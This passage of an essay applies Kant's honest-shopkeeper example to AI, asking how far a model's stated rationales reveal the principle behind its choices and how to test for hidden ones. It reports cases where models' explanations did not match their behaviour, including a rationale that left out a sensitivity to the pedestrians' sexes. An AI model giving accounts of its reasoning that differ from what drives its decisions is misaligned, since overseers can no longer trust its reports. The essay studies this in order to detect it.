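In the example with two maxims, the avowal raised the investigator's belief in inaction by three percentage points, and the swapped case lowered it by 47 points. This suggests that avowals settle nothing. If the shopkeeper says he is honest and a hundred unwitnessed sales turn out to have been honest, the neighbour believes him because of the sales, and would have thought him honest even if he had said nothing.

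But she would have had to know which sales to look at. As Kant's remark about "an infinity of conjectures" implies, any record fits many principles, and an avowal singles out one to test. If a dilemma varies in nine features, a model might be influenced by any one of them or by any of the 36 pairs. An investigator who tests all 45 possibilities, and accepts any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, should expect about two false discoveries even if none of them matters. If the model names one feature in advance and she tests only that, the chance of a false discovery is 5%.

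*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tests models' rationales in much this way. It sorted decisions by the kind of rationale the model gave, then changed the cases so that a model acting on that rationale should decide differently. When a model appealed to expected value, meaning the likely gains and losses, its decision changed as predicted in 59% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. The rationales were useful guesses but needed checking. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, mentioned an increased probability in 92% to 97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

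An avowal can also be too vague to help. In the first stage of that study, at least 92% of each model's rationales appealed to expected value, so the appeal could not distinguish one policy from another.

Worse, an avowal can draw attention away from the right test. Nothing in GPT-5.2's talk of active measures suggested swapping the pedestrians' sexes. If the researchers had varied only the features in its explanation, they might have confirmed its account. The investigator therefore has to add rival maxims that are missing from the model's account, including discreditable ones. To find them, she can use a distinction that *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows from economics, between the principles a model states in general terms and the preferences its concrete choices reveal. Where the two differ, she has reason to look for an unmentioned maxim.

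Evidence that confirms an avowal doesn't settle with certainty which maxim was acted on, because no finite number of tests rules out every other maxim. Tests can give reasonable confidence, and they will usually supply most of it for a model that anyone can run a thousand times.

The neighbour has fewer tests, so the avowal can matter more to her. Suppose she will make the shopkeeper trustee of an orphan's inheritance only if she is at least 85% confident that he is honest, and she starts at 50%. An honest man would make the shopkeeper's avowal with probability 0.9 and a prudent one with probability 0.2, so hearing it raises her confidence to 82%. She also learns that he once charged a fair price when nobody was watching. This is twice as likely if he is honest, and would raise her confidence to 67% on its own. Neither piece of evidence is enough by itself, but together they give odds of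 9 to 1, or 90%.
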